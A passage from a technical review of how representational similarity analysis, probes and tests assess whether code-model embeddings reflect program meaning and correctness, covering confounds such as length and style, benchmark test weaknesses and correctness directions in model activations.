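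The similarity measure reported as RSA averages similarity over matched pairs, without comparing them with unmatched pairs. If all programs look alike at some layer, a function and its renamed copy will look alike there too. Suppose that at one layer matched pairs have an average similarity of 0.95 and random pairs 0.93, while at another layer the averages are 0.85 and 0.60. The first layer has the higher matched-pair similarity, but it separates matched pairs from random ones by only 0.02, compared with 0.25 at the second.

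Diera and colleagues computed this difference for solutions to the same problem in different languages, after applying their two controls. It was largest from the middle layers onwards, which broadly supports the idea of concept layers. In CodeLlama, random pairs were also least similar around the middle layers. If Llama-3.1-8B behaves the same way, subtracting a random-pair baseline would make its middle layers stand out more.

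Yin and colleagues' best evidence comes from a separate test of clone detection, the task of recognising programs that do the same thing. The test included non-matching pairs, so uniformly high similarity could not produce a good score. They counted two programs as clones if their cosine similarity was above a threshold. Performance peaked at layer 9 in Llama and layer 38 in Qwen, with F1 scores of 0.82 and about 0.86, where 1 means no missed clones and no false alarms. When asked directly whether two programs were equivalent, the same models scored 0.68 and 0.77. Distances in the middle layers therefore carry useful information about function, though programs with the same function may also share other features that make them easier to match.

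### Names, style and function in newer models

Variable names also affect code embeddings. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which random or misleading names made code search and clone detection worse, with misleading names often doing more damage. It also cites a study in which probes recovered syntax and naming from code models more easily than program equivalence.

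Renaming variables could show how much their names contributed to CodeBERT's code-only scores. If replacing every variable name with a random string made the scores fall sharply, much of the match with the descriptions had come from the words in those names. Some of the fall might come from the strangeness of the random strings, so a second version with ordinary but uninformative names, such as `a` and `b`, would be a useful check.

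Author style is less likely to inflate a score based on descriptions, but it can hide a relationship with meaning. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly style and function affect distances in 14 embedding models from 2022 to 2025. They tested function with the cross-language search for solutions to the same problem. They tested style on programs by 50 authors per language, checking whether a program's ten nearest neighbours in the same language included another program by the same author. Six of the models show the range of results.

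| Model | Released | Same problem, other language | Same author, same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 2025 | 0.996 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.991 | 0.323 |
| Doubao-Large | 2024 | 0.865 | 0.601 |
| TE3-Large | 2024 | 0.500 | 0.948 |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 2025 | 0.142 | 0.973 |
| UniXcoder | 2022 | 0.126 | 0.888 |

Random guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time in the first task and about 18% of the time in the second. Across all 14 models, the two success rates had a correlation of −0.932. This correlation largely reflects a difference between two groups of models. Six models found the same problem at least 94% of the time and the same author less than half the time, while five found the same problem at most 18% of the time and the same author at least 89% of the time. Within the first group there is no clear trade-off, since CodeR scored highest on both tasks.

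A model whose distances reflect style may still contain information about function. When Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict authors and algorithm tags from the same embeddings, the two accuracies correlated at only −0.473. CodeR found a program by the same author less than half the time, but a probe identified the author from CodeR's embeddings with an F1 score of 0.80 to 0.87, depending on the language. RSA would largely miss this information because it compares only the distances between embeddings.

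Several recent models find solutions to the same problem across languages almost every time, so the mostly form-based distances in the 2022 CodeBERT study are not an inherent limitation of code embeddings. Newer and larger models do not always do this well, however. Llama-Embed-8B, a 2025 model with 8 billion parameters, did little better on function than the much smaller UniXcoder. The models probably differ because of what they learned to treat as similar during training. Sun and colleagues also could not rule out that some models had seen these public contest problems in training.

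### How far a harmless edit moves a program

Sun and colleagues also measured which changes in form move an embedding most. They started with 100 functions in each of C++, Java and Python and had a language model rewrite them in five ways, at three strengths. Every rewrite had to pass 100 tests, which left 4,500 pairs of programs that behaved the same on those tests. They measured the shift as 100 times the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and rewritten programs. The table shows the average shifts for the strongest version of four kinds of rewrite.

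| Model | Loops and branches | Names and formatting | Division into functions | Added dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-Code-3 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| CodeR | 7.3 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| Ada-002 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| UniXcoder | 16.7 | 28.8 | 37.1 | 45.3 |

Rewriting loops and branches moved the embeddings least in all 14 models. Adding dead code, which never affects the result, moved them most in 13. Dead code also makes a program longer, so length may explain part of the shift.

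Sun and colleagues conclude that models good at finding code with the same function tend to ignore changes in implementation. That is true on average, but Ada-002 is an exception in their table. Its embeddings moved much less than CodeR's under every kind of rewrite, yet it found solutions to the same problem only half as often. This may be because Ada-002 places all programs close together, so even a relatively large shift looks small. Like Yin and colleagues, Sun and colleagues do not use the average distance between unrelated programs as a baseline. Dividing each shift by that distance would show how large it is relative to the model's usual spacing between programs.

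### Removing a confound from the score

Some remedies restrict which programs are compared. Analysing one language at a time prevents differences in programming language from affecting the distances between embeddings, and length matching narrows the range of lengths. Liu and Shu recommend a version of matching that discards fewer items. They divide texts into five bands by length, compare texts only within each band, and average the results. An RSA study could do the same if each band contained enough programs.

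Centring the vectors does not eliminate the effect of text length. After Liu and Shu centred their DeBERTa embeddings, the average similarity was 0.34 for comments cut to 10 words, 0.03 at 40 words and 0.32 at 150. The shortest and longest texts each lay in their own region away from the average embedding, so centring replaced one relationship with length by another. They also found that centring can reverse a real effect, which is a reason to report results both with and without it.

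Liu and Shu tested how much of a result was due to length by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length and repeating the analysis. The replacements reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between two political groups. For RSA, a researcher could run the permutation test but shuffle programs only among others of similar length. The average of the shuffled scores would estimate the score that length alone produces.

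Partial correlation removes the confound from the score itself. It requires a third matrix, L, that records the confound for every pair of programs. With D for the model's matrix and R for the reference, the partial correlation is

> ρ(D, R | L) = [ρ(D, R) − ρ(D, L) · ρ(R, L)] / √[(1 − ρ(D, L)²)(1 − ρ(R, L)²)]

Suppose the raw score is 0.30, and length correlates at 0.60 with the model's matrix and 0.40 with the reference. Length alone would produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, which leaves 0.06. Dividing that 0.06 by √(0.64 × 0.84), or 0.73, gives a partial correlation of 0.08, so most of the apparent match was due to length. If length had the same correlation with the model's matrix but none with the reference, the partial correlation would be 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.38. The raw score would then understate the match, because length was only adding noise.

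The correction depends on what the matrix L contains. In the example with four random programs, the model's matrix and the reference rank all the pairs in the same order. If L contained differences in length, the partial correlation would still be 1, even though length alone produced the match. If L contained 1/m + 1/n, it would correlate perfectly with both matrices. There would be no variation left to explain, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

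Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed a closely related method for comparing two networks. Similar images stay close together even in randomised networks, so in one test on images, two networks with heavily randomised parameters had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy. To correct for this, Cui and colleagues measured the similarities between the raw images, used linear regression to subtract their contribution from each network's similarity matrix, and compared what remained. The trained pair then scored higher than the randomised pair, as expected, at 0.72 compared with 0.43.

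Cui and colleagues' version of the correction for RSA subtracts the confound from the distances and then computes a Spearman correlation between the remainders. Partial correlation converts everything to ranks first, so the two methods usually give similar but not identical results. Cui and colleagues assume that the confound's contribution is linear and additive. The correction helped mainly in early layers, perhaps because this assumption fails in later ones.

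For code, the matrix of raw inputs could record the share of tokens that two programs do not have in common. A researcher can also control for several confounds at once by including a matrix for each in a regression. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), which compares language models with brain activity, uses this method to estimate each model's contribution while accounting for other models and nuisance variables.

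A correction can also remove too much. Programs that do similar things are often similar in length and share tokens because of what they do. For example, most programs that sort a list need comparisons, and most are longer than a program that adds two numbers. Subtracting length and shared tokens removes this real connection along with the spurious one. If a score remains after the correction, length and shared tokens cannot explain it, at least as L measures them. If the score disappears, the model may have relied on form, or form and meaning may have been too closely linked in those programs to separate. Rewriting the programs without changing their behaviour can help decide between these explanations, because it changes form but not meaning.

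## Correct and incorrect programs, and the comparison with tests

A small edit can break a program while leaving its text almost unchanged. If embeddings reflect behaviour, such an edit should change them more than renaming variables does. Naik and colleagues looked for this effect using the rejected contest submissions they had left out of their other experiments. They gave CodeBERT the code without the descriptions and computed separate RSA scores for the correct and incorrect submissions. The correct submissions scored higher in all six languages, whatever the amount of fine-tuning. Naik and colleagues conclude that this comparison offers an "intrinsic evaluation alternative" to running programs against tests.

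Another result from the same experiment weakens that conclusion. At layer 11, fine-tuning on code search raised the scores of correct and incorrect submissions equally. Naik and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest that CodeBERT may have learned surface patterns. But the fine-tuning used only correct programs, so it did not reward separating the two groups. A program that almost solves a problem still matches that problem's description better than it matches any other description, so a good search model should place the two close together.

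### One missing line

Naik and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two Python submissions to problem p03261. The programs check a list of words from a game in which each word must start with the last letter of the one before, and no word may occur twice. This is the main loop, slightly simplified:

```python
L = [first]
last = first[-1]
ans = 'Yes'
for w in other_words:
    if w in L:
        ans = 'No'
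    if last == w[0]:
        last = w[-1]
        L.append(w)    # only in the correct submission
    else:
        ans = 'No'
```

Without the marked line, `L` contains only the first word, so the program misses repeats of any other word. For the list eagle, english, house, english, the correct submission prints `No` and the incorrect one prints `Yes`.

The correct and incorrect programs have the same description, so in the reference matrix the distance between them is 0, and both are equally far from any given third program. If a researcher swapped their embeddings, the RSA score would stay the same, however different the embeddings were. A score for a set that contains both programs therefore cannot show which one is correct.

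Scoring correct and incorrect submissions separately avoids this problem but creates another. The missing line lowers the incorrect set's score only if it makes the program's distances from programs for other problems match the distances between descriptions less well. A bug could just as easily make them match better. A behaviour-based reference would separate the two submissions directly, but building it would require running them.

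### Scores for sets and verdicts on programs

A test checks one program, whereas an RSA score describes a whole set of programs. A researcher could try to score a single program by correlating its distances to all the others with the corresponding distances between descriptions. With one program for each of the 255 test problems, this correlation would use 254 distances. Its standard error would be about 0.06 even if the distances were independent, and two programs that differ in one line would probably have nearly equal scores. The score also has no obvious pass mark, because a correct program for an unusual problem might score lower than a faulty program for a typical one.

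A real average difference between correct and incorrect programs can still be of little use for judging a single program. In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) took 939 Python tasks, each with a correct program and up to four faulty variants. Nearly all the variants contained a single targeted edit, and each failed at least one test. They used 23 embedding models to measure how close each program was to the task's description. Unlike RSA, this method compares code with text directly, but it too depends on whether embeddings reflect small faults.

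In 86,135 comparisons, the faulty variant was at least as close to the description as the correct program 44.3% of the time. With so many comparisons, a significance test would easily detect the small preference for correct programs, but anyone who used closeness to the description to choose between two programs would be wrong nearly half the time.

Kapoor and Khan also varied how many faulty variants of each program were in the search pool. The table shows how often the best model, Gemini Embedding 2, ranked a correct program first, out of nearly 4,700 programs. The last column shows how often a random pick from the correct program and its variants would be correct.

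| Faulty variants in the pool | Correct program ranked first | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 67.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 50.7% | 33% |
| 3 | 40.2% | 25% |
| 4 | 33.1% | 20% |

The model almost always identified the right task but only modestly favored the version that worked. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the best models with public weights, ranked the correct program first 21.4% of the time with four variants, barely better than random choice. In four models that Kapoor and Khan tested further, putting two to four faults in the same function changed the error rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so distance from the description was a poor measure of how badly a program was broken.

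The faults in this study were mechanical edits, such as replacing one comparison operator with another, and may not resemble programmers' mistakes. *CoQuIR* (2025) used naturally occurring code, with correctness labels from contest verdicts and recorded bug fixes. It reports that most of the 23 retrieval models it tested had no explicit preference for high-quality code and often ranked buggy or insecure programs above better ones. Training with information about code quality improved the results, so this weakness is not inherent in embeddings.

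### Differences between the two groups

Correct submissions may have scored higher in the CodeBERT study because the two sets differed in ways unrelated to correctness. In Go, for example, Naik and colleagues had an average of 89 correct submissions per problem and 41 incorrect ones. The number of programs should not bias a correlation much, but a different mix of problems in each set can.

Suppose three problems have 100 submissions each in the correct set, but 100, 100 and 10 in the incorrect set. Pairing each submission for the first problem with each one for the second gives 10,000 pairs in both sets, which is a third of the pairs between different problems in the correct set but 83% in the incorrect set. The two scores could then differ even if every incorrect program had the same embedding as a correct program for the same problem.

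Python is the fairest comparison because the sets of correct and incorrect submissions were almost the same size. If the researchers took at most 100 submissions of each kind per problem, the mix of problems was almost identical too. Correct submissions still scored higher, so neither set size nor problem mix is likely to explain the difference in Python.

The correct and incorrect programs also differ in other ways. Contest sites reject programs that print wrong answers, crash, fail to compile or run too slowly, and Naik and colleagues do not say which of these they included. A program that runs too slowly may still compute the right function. An unfinished program may be unusually short, and length affects embeddings regardless of what the program does. Naik and colleagues also report no significance test for the difference between the two scores.

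### A matched design

A better experiment would use three versions of one program for each problem. The first is correct, the second has one small edit that makes it fail a test, and the third has an edit of similar size that leaves its behaviour unchanged. The researcher would compute separate RSA scores for the set of correct programs, the set of faulty ones and the set of harmlessly edited ones. The sets would share the same reference matrix, the same mix of problems and almost the same program lengths.

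The set with harmless edits shows how much any small edit changes the score. If the score falls by the same amount for faulty and harmless edits, RSA is responding to the change in form. If it falls more for the faulty edits, that would be evidence that RSA responds to correctness.

The researcher can check whether the extra fall could be due to chance by randomly swapping the faulty and harmlessly edited programs within each problem (a permutation test). A bootstrap over problems would show how much the extra fall depends on the problems chosen.

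Much of the material already exists. Kapoor and Khan's tasks supply correct and faulty versions. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) made faulty programs by applying 20 kinds of edit, such as deleting a statement or replacing `+` with `-`, to the solutions to two sets of Python problems. HumanEval has 164 short, self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that use external libraries. They ran every edited program against the tests and kept 4,566 failing programs from HumanEval and 27,928 from BigCodeBench.

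They discarded the edited programs that still passed, but those could form the harmlessly edited set if the tests are thorough enough. Contest submissions could add more natural faults. A contestant's last rejected program and the accepted one after it may differ by as little as the two submissions to p03261.

The experiment would still rely on tests to sort the programs. When Kapoor and Khan asked earlier language models to write faulty programs, 127 of the 400 results were correct. The labels in the CodeBERT study also came from the contest sites' tests. A matched design could show whether RSA responds to correctness, but a positive result would not identify the faulty programs in a new set.

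### What passing a test establishes

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a program plausible if it passes a given set of tests. Correctness is stronger, since a correct program behaves as intended on every input it is meant to handle. Whether a program counts as plausible also depends on the software that runs the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an early evaluation of automatic repairs to the PHP interpreter in which the repaired interpreter was part of the software that checked its own test results.

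The two submissions to p03261 show that whether a test reveals a fault depends on its input. They give different answers only for lists that obey the letter rule and in which some word is repeated but the first word is not. The list eagle, english, house, eagle would not reveal the fault, because both programs print `No` when the first word is repeated. If the contest site had tested only lists on which the two programs agree, the faulty submission would have counted as correct.

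For models that generate code, researchers usually summarise test results with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. They generate n programs for each problem and count the number that pass, c. Atharva Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, gives the formula, which an earlier paper introduced:

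> pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that none of k programs chosen at random from the n pass. If 3 out of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Like an RSA score, pass@k describes a whole set, but it is calculated from whether each individual program passes.

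Atharva Naik examined whether embeddings could replace test results. He evaluated CodeBERTScore, which uses CodeBERT's token vectors to compare a generated program with a reference solution. Across the output of ten models on two benchmarks, its scores had a correlation of 0.16 with whether programs passed their tests and 0.72 with how closely their text matched the reference solution. The two figures use different correlation coefficients, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that CodeBERTScore is much better at estimating how much editing a program needs than at predicting whether it works.

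### Test suites that accept too much or too little

In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold, and models' pass@k scores fell. *OJBench* (2025) found that all the models' scores on contest problems also fell as the number of tests grew. Recent audits have found similarly weak tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents write patches (changes to existing code) to resolve reported issues in real software. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the software that reads the test results. This exposed 345 faulty patches that had counted as successes in two versions of the benchmark.

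In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated tests for code that the original tests did not reach, then created plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. One issue required the program to convert a password to a string before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already strings, so it accepted 25 patches that lacked the conversion.

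Estimates of how often passing patches are wrong vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study that found 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong, and another that found 12.75% among 251 patches from a single agent. The studies examined different agents and used different checks, so the figures do not show a trend.

Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to 257 problems, which reduced the average share of incorrect solutions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. But on 134 of the problems, the new tests lowered the pass rate of solutions verified as correct. Some of the rejected solutions had real faults in rare cases, while others failed because a test was too slow. *AetherCode* (2025) recommends judging a test suite by both the share of correct programs it passes and the share of incorrect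 programs it rejects.

Even the original tests for those 257 problems let through far fewer faulty programs than a comparison of embeddings probably would. The tests passed about 8% of incorrect solutions, whereas the embeddings in Kapoor and Khan's study ranked the faulty program equal to or above the correct one in 44% of comparisons. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only rough. A failed test also gives the programmer a specific input to help find the fault.

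### A direction for correctness

RSA uses every coordinate to compute distances, so it can miss a signal that occupies a small part of the vectors. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, searched for such a signal directly. They gave a language model pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task and recorded the last token's vector at each layer. They subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences varied most. A new program's correctness score is the position of its vector along this direction.

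In the 2026 study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a simpler method generally works better. It subtracts the average vector of the incorrect programs, ā₋, from that of the correct programs, ā₊:

> v = ā₊ − ā₋
>
> score(x) = h(x) · v / ‖v‖

Here h(x) is the vector for program x, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. For example, if the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0) and a program's score is the first coordinate of h(x). The method needs labelled pairs to find v, but no further training to score new programs.

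Ribeiro and colleagues tested these directions on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they used the model's vectors to pick the one correct program out of four, so random choice would succeed 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, the best setting averaged the vectors over the program's tokens and used a prompt that did not mention correctness. This setting identified the correct program in 71% to 77% of tasks, depending on the model. On HumanEval, the last token's vector usually worked better than the average, so researchers can't assume that the best setting for one benchmark will be the best for another.

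The source of the labelled pairs mattered too. The table gives the accuracy averaged over models and settings.

| Source of the labelled pairs | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks in the same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+, a set of beginner-level Python problems | 35% | 43% |
| Tasks and programs written by a language model | 22% | 42% |

On BigCodeBench, a direction from a poorly matched source did no better than chance. One explanation is that the directions partly reflect style. In these tests, the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the three wrong ones were failed attempts by language models. A direction could therefore do well by capturing the style of reference solutions.

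The earlier results of Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues fit this explanation. In a separate experiment, they ranked ten programs that the same model had written for each task, which removed the difference in authorship. Ranking by the direction from BigCodeBench pairs then put a working program first less often than random choice did, for all four models. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the rate was 4.9%, compared with 5.7% for random choice. The differences are small because few of the programs worked, but the large advantage from the four-way test disappeared. Results on HumanEval were mixed, with a clear gain for one model and a clear loss for another.

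Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove such incidental differences by using pairs that differed only in the fault. The resulting direction separated unseen BigCodeBench pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy. But in the original four-way test its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 56.7% for directions based on failed attempts. Using the benchmark's own programs to choose the layer raised its accuracy to only 32.9%. On HumanEval the drop was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%. Adding versions of the faulty programs that had the same faults but were written differently made little difference on either benchmark.

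The 83.3% result suggests that small faults detectably change a model's vectors, even though they hardly affect the distances in Kapoor and Khan's study. The two studies used different models, but a weak signal in a few directions would explain both results. It is less clear what this signal represents, since it may reflect how unusual mechanically edited code is rather than what the code does.

Correctness directions could help a developer decide which of several candidate programs to test first. The score has no natural cutoff, so it works better for ranking candidates than for accepting or rejecting a single program.

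| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with descriptions | Embeddings of a set of programs and of their descriptions | One score for the whole set | Which of two programs for the same problem is correct |
| Correctness direction | A model's internal vectors and pairs of programs already labelled correct or incorrect | A score for each program, for ranking candidates | Faults unlike those in the labelled pairs; it may also mistake style for correctness |
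| Tests | Code that runs, inputs and expected results | A pass or fail for each program on each input | Faults on inputs that nobody tried; tests that are too narrow also reject valid programs |

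## Whether matching geometry shows that a model uses meaning

An RSA score is direct evidence only about how a model's embeddings are arranged. If a code model's embeddings closely match a good reference, even after controls for length and style, then programs with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The match is not direct evidence for the stronger conclusions researchers often want to draw, such as that someone could read what a program does from its embedding, or that the model uses this information when it writes code. In experiments with small networks on controlled tasks, networks that relied on unrelated features got high scores, and networks that computed the same function got low ones.

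### High scores from unrelated features

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, compared image-recognition networks that they had trained to rely on different features. One network learned to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as ships and dogs. For another, the researchers added a single pixel to every training image, at a location that depended only on the category. This second network classified images perfectly with the pixel but performed near chance without it. The pixel did not affect the first network's accuracy.

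The researchers had chosen the ten pixel locations so that categories close together in the first network also had pixels close together in the image. The two sets of distances correlated at over 0.9. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. A third network relied on a pixel just as completely, but its pixel locations were unrelated to the category distances, and its RSA score with the first network was much lower.

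The same manipulation worked with brain recordings from macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. A network that relied on a small white patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on the ordinary images did.

In both experiments, the researchers fitted the pixel locations to the matrix they wanted to imitate, and such a fit is unlikely to occur by coincidence in practice. They therefore ran another experiment, using human brain data, and placed the pixels by an obvious hierarchy. Pixels for animate things were close together and further from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The network trained on these images again matched the brain data as well as a normal network, while random locations gave a significantly lower score. Many visual properties follow a similar hierarchy. For example, cats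 resemble dogs in colour and texture as well as shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that misleading matches are plausible in real datasets, though they have not shown that such matches explain any published result.

Programming problems have hierarchies too. Maze problems usually supply a grid, and route problems usually supply a list of connections, so programs for similar problems often begin by reading similar input. A model sensitive only to those opening lines could arrange programs in roughly the same way as their descriptions, even if it encoded nothing about the algorithms. Controls for length and shared tokens would remove only part of this match.

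Choosing different test items can reveal the problem. In a simpler demonstration, Dujmović and colleagues compared two fixed rules for the similarity of points in a plane, one based on the straight-line distance between the points and the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The rules agreed for clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), because these differ in both position and direction. The correlation between the rules was low for clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but lie in the same direction. An RSA study of code could likewise include programs that read similar input but use different algorithms.

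Dujmović and colleagues still recommend RSA when the reference represents a definite hypothesis, but they consider it risky when the reference comes from another complex system whose features are unknown. By that standard, problem labels and program outputs are safer references than BERT's distances between descriptions.

### Information that hardly affects the distances

A network can also compute a feature perfectly while the distances between its representations barely reflect that feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two unrelated features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to report both without error on lists it had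 not seen.

In the layer just before the output, both features had the same role, since the network only had to turn each into a yes or no. But in a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer's vectors and the hard one for only about 5%. When they kept only the two directions in which the vectors varied most, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one.

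An example with four programs shows how such an imbalance can affect an RSA score. Two programs sum a list and two find its maximum, and each pair has one version with a loop and one with recursion. Suppose a model's vectors have two coordinates. The first is 0 for a loop and 3 for recursion, and the second is 0 for a sum and 1 for a maximum. The table gives the Euclidean distances between the vectors and two sets of reference distances, one for function and one for style, where 0 means the same and 1 means different.

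| Pairs | Distance in the model | Function reference | Style reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same style, different function (2 pairs) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same function, different style (2 pairs) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both different (2 pairs) | 3.16 | 1 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.87 with the style reference and exactly 0 with the function reference, even though the second coordinate alone is enough to tell what each program computes. With many programs of each kind, the scores would rise to about 0.89 and 0.45, because some pairs would then match in both style and function.

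Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other. There can be several natural ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can check that exactly one of A and B is true by computing "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". These methods produce different intermediate results and different vectors. This also complicates the noise ceiling, because a disagreement between two systems may reflect different ways of doing the same computation rather than noise.

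Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the network still represented the easy feature more strongly. They found similar biases in transformers, along with some exceptions. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. The more weakly represented feature is therefore not always the more complex one. But a program's form is usually easier to detect than its function, so a code model might represent function accurately and still get a low score.

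The imbalance can also change during training. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on an artificial language in which each of 800 inputs described a coloured shape. The output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The researchers knew which inputs shared a colour or a shape, so they had an exact reference for the models' geometry. Early in training, the correlation between the two was close to 1 for some models. It then fell as the distances between inputs with different labels became more equal.

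In the final form of that arrangement, a red circle is no closer to a red square than to a blue star. The eight groups still identify every colour and shape, but the correlation with the reference would be only about 0.71. It would be that high only because inputs with the same label are the most similar in both matrices. These models were small and were trained on the same data many times, so the decline may not occur in ordinary language-model training.

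### Different distances for the same function

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example in which two networks represent the same information equally well and in the same manner, but have different distances. Each network represents a direction x on a circle with four units. A unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction θᵢ and not at all to directions 90° or more away:

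> hᵢ(x) = max(0, cos(x − θᵢ))

The preferred directions are 90° apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle. A suitable linear readout recovers x perfectly at every angle, but the distances change with the angle. For the three directions −25°, 25° and 65°, the formula gives these cosine similarities.

| Pair | True angle between them | Units at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Units at 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
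|---|---|---|---|
| −25° and 25° | 50° | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 25° and 65° | 40° | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| −25° and 65° | 90° | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The network in the last column has an RSA score of 1 when compared with the true angles. The other network scores 0.5 because it represents the pair 50° apart as more similar than the pair 40° apart. How well each network can identify a direction does not explain this difference.

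To see whether this happens in trained networks, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 of them to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of a handwritten character, then compared those with 15 active units. The similarity between a network's vectors for two images 25° apart depended on where its units' preferred rotations lay (correlation 0.76), but its reconstruction error did not (0.03). The CKA between two networks fell steadily as the gap between their preferred rotations grew (correlation −0.91).

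The effect shrinks when many units overlap. If each unit responds to the same range of directions as before, a similarity can change by at most 0.5 with four units and about 0.025 with sixteen. But training can bring the effect back. In one experiment, 15 units gradually aligned until they pointed in only four directions.

It is unclear how far this result applies to code, because the proof covers only tasks that treat every rotation alike. The nearest equivalent to a rotation in programming is renaming variables, which leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. But a model that predicts the next token has to reproduce the names, so its task does not treat all names alike.

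### When the arrangement is what matters

These results count against using RSA to infer what a model computes, but they matter much less if the purpose is nearest-neighbour search. A search tool compares distances, so information that barely affects the distances barely affects its results. In the example with four programs, a user who searched for programs similar to the recursive sum would get the recursive maximum first, not the sum with a loop. The function score of 0 fairly indicates how poorly that search would work, even though the vectors contain the right information. However, RSA gives most of its weight to pairs that a search would never return, so a direct test of retrieval is better where one is available.

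RSA also has no training step, so it cannot learn the task itself. A high score means the relationship with the reference was already present in the distances, though a confound may explain that relationship.

A stronger, philosophical defence relies on Churchland's proposal that a state's content consists in its relations to a system's other states. On this view, if the distances between states match in two systems, their representations match by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the match may disappear when researchers change the test items. They add that Churchland's view leaves out what most researchers want to know, such as whether a visual system identifies objects by their shape or by how they reflect light.

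### What a trained probe adds

A trained probe can find information that hardly affects the distances. Jin and Rinard note in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) that researchers usually treat a probe's high accuracy as evidence that the model has learned the property the probe predicts. In the example with four programs, a probe would learn to weight the second coordinate heavily and would identify the function every time.

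This flexibility makes high accuracy harder to interpret. The input may already contain the answer in a simple form. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The probe may also compute the answer itself. Suppose a vector stored only the commands of a program, such as "turn right, turn right, move". A sufficiently powerful probe could learn what the commands do and work out which way a robot ends up facing. Its accuracy would then show that the model had stored the commands, not that it had computed the robot's direction.

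Jin and Rinard designed their experiment with Karel programs to separate these possibilities. Their interventional baseline changes the meanings of the commands, so that "turn right" might mean "move", but leaves the model and its vectors unchanged. They recompute the robot's states under the new meanings and train a second probe to predict them. If the vectors contain only a list of commands, both probes must derive the states from that list, so the second should do about as well as the first. If the model has already computed the states under the original meanings, the first probe should do better.

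The first probe did better, but its advantage was smaller when the classifier was larger. The comparison is fair only if the replacement meanings are about as easy to learn as the original ones.

Jin and Rinard also followed the model through training. In the last quarter of training, the share of correct programs it generated rose from 25% to over 90%, and the probes' accuracy rose as well. Over the second half, probe accuracy explained 82% to 90% of the variation in the share of correct programs, depending on the probe. The probes could also predict states the robot would reach after commands that the model had not yet written. Two steps ahead, the largest probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for someone who knew the current state exactly and guessed that it would not change.

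These results make it more likely that the model used the states to choose its commands, but they do not prove it. Two abilities can improve together during training without one depending on the other. The baseline changes the definition of the language, not the model's internal state, so it can separate the model's contribution from the probe's, but it cannot show whether the model relies on what the probe finds. It is also unclear whether recent models rely on the correctness directions found in them.

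### Changing the state and running the program

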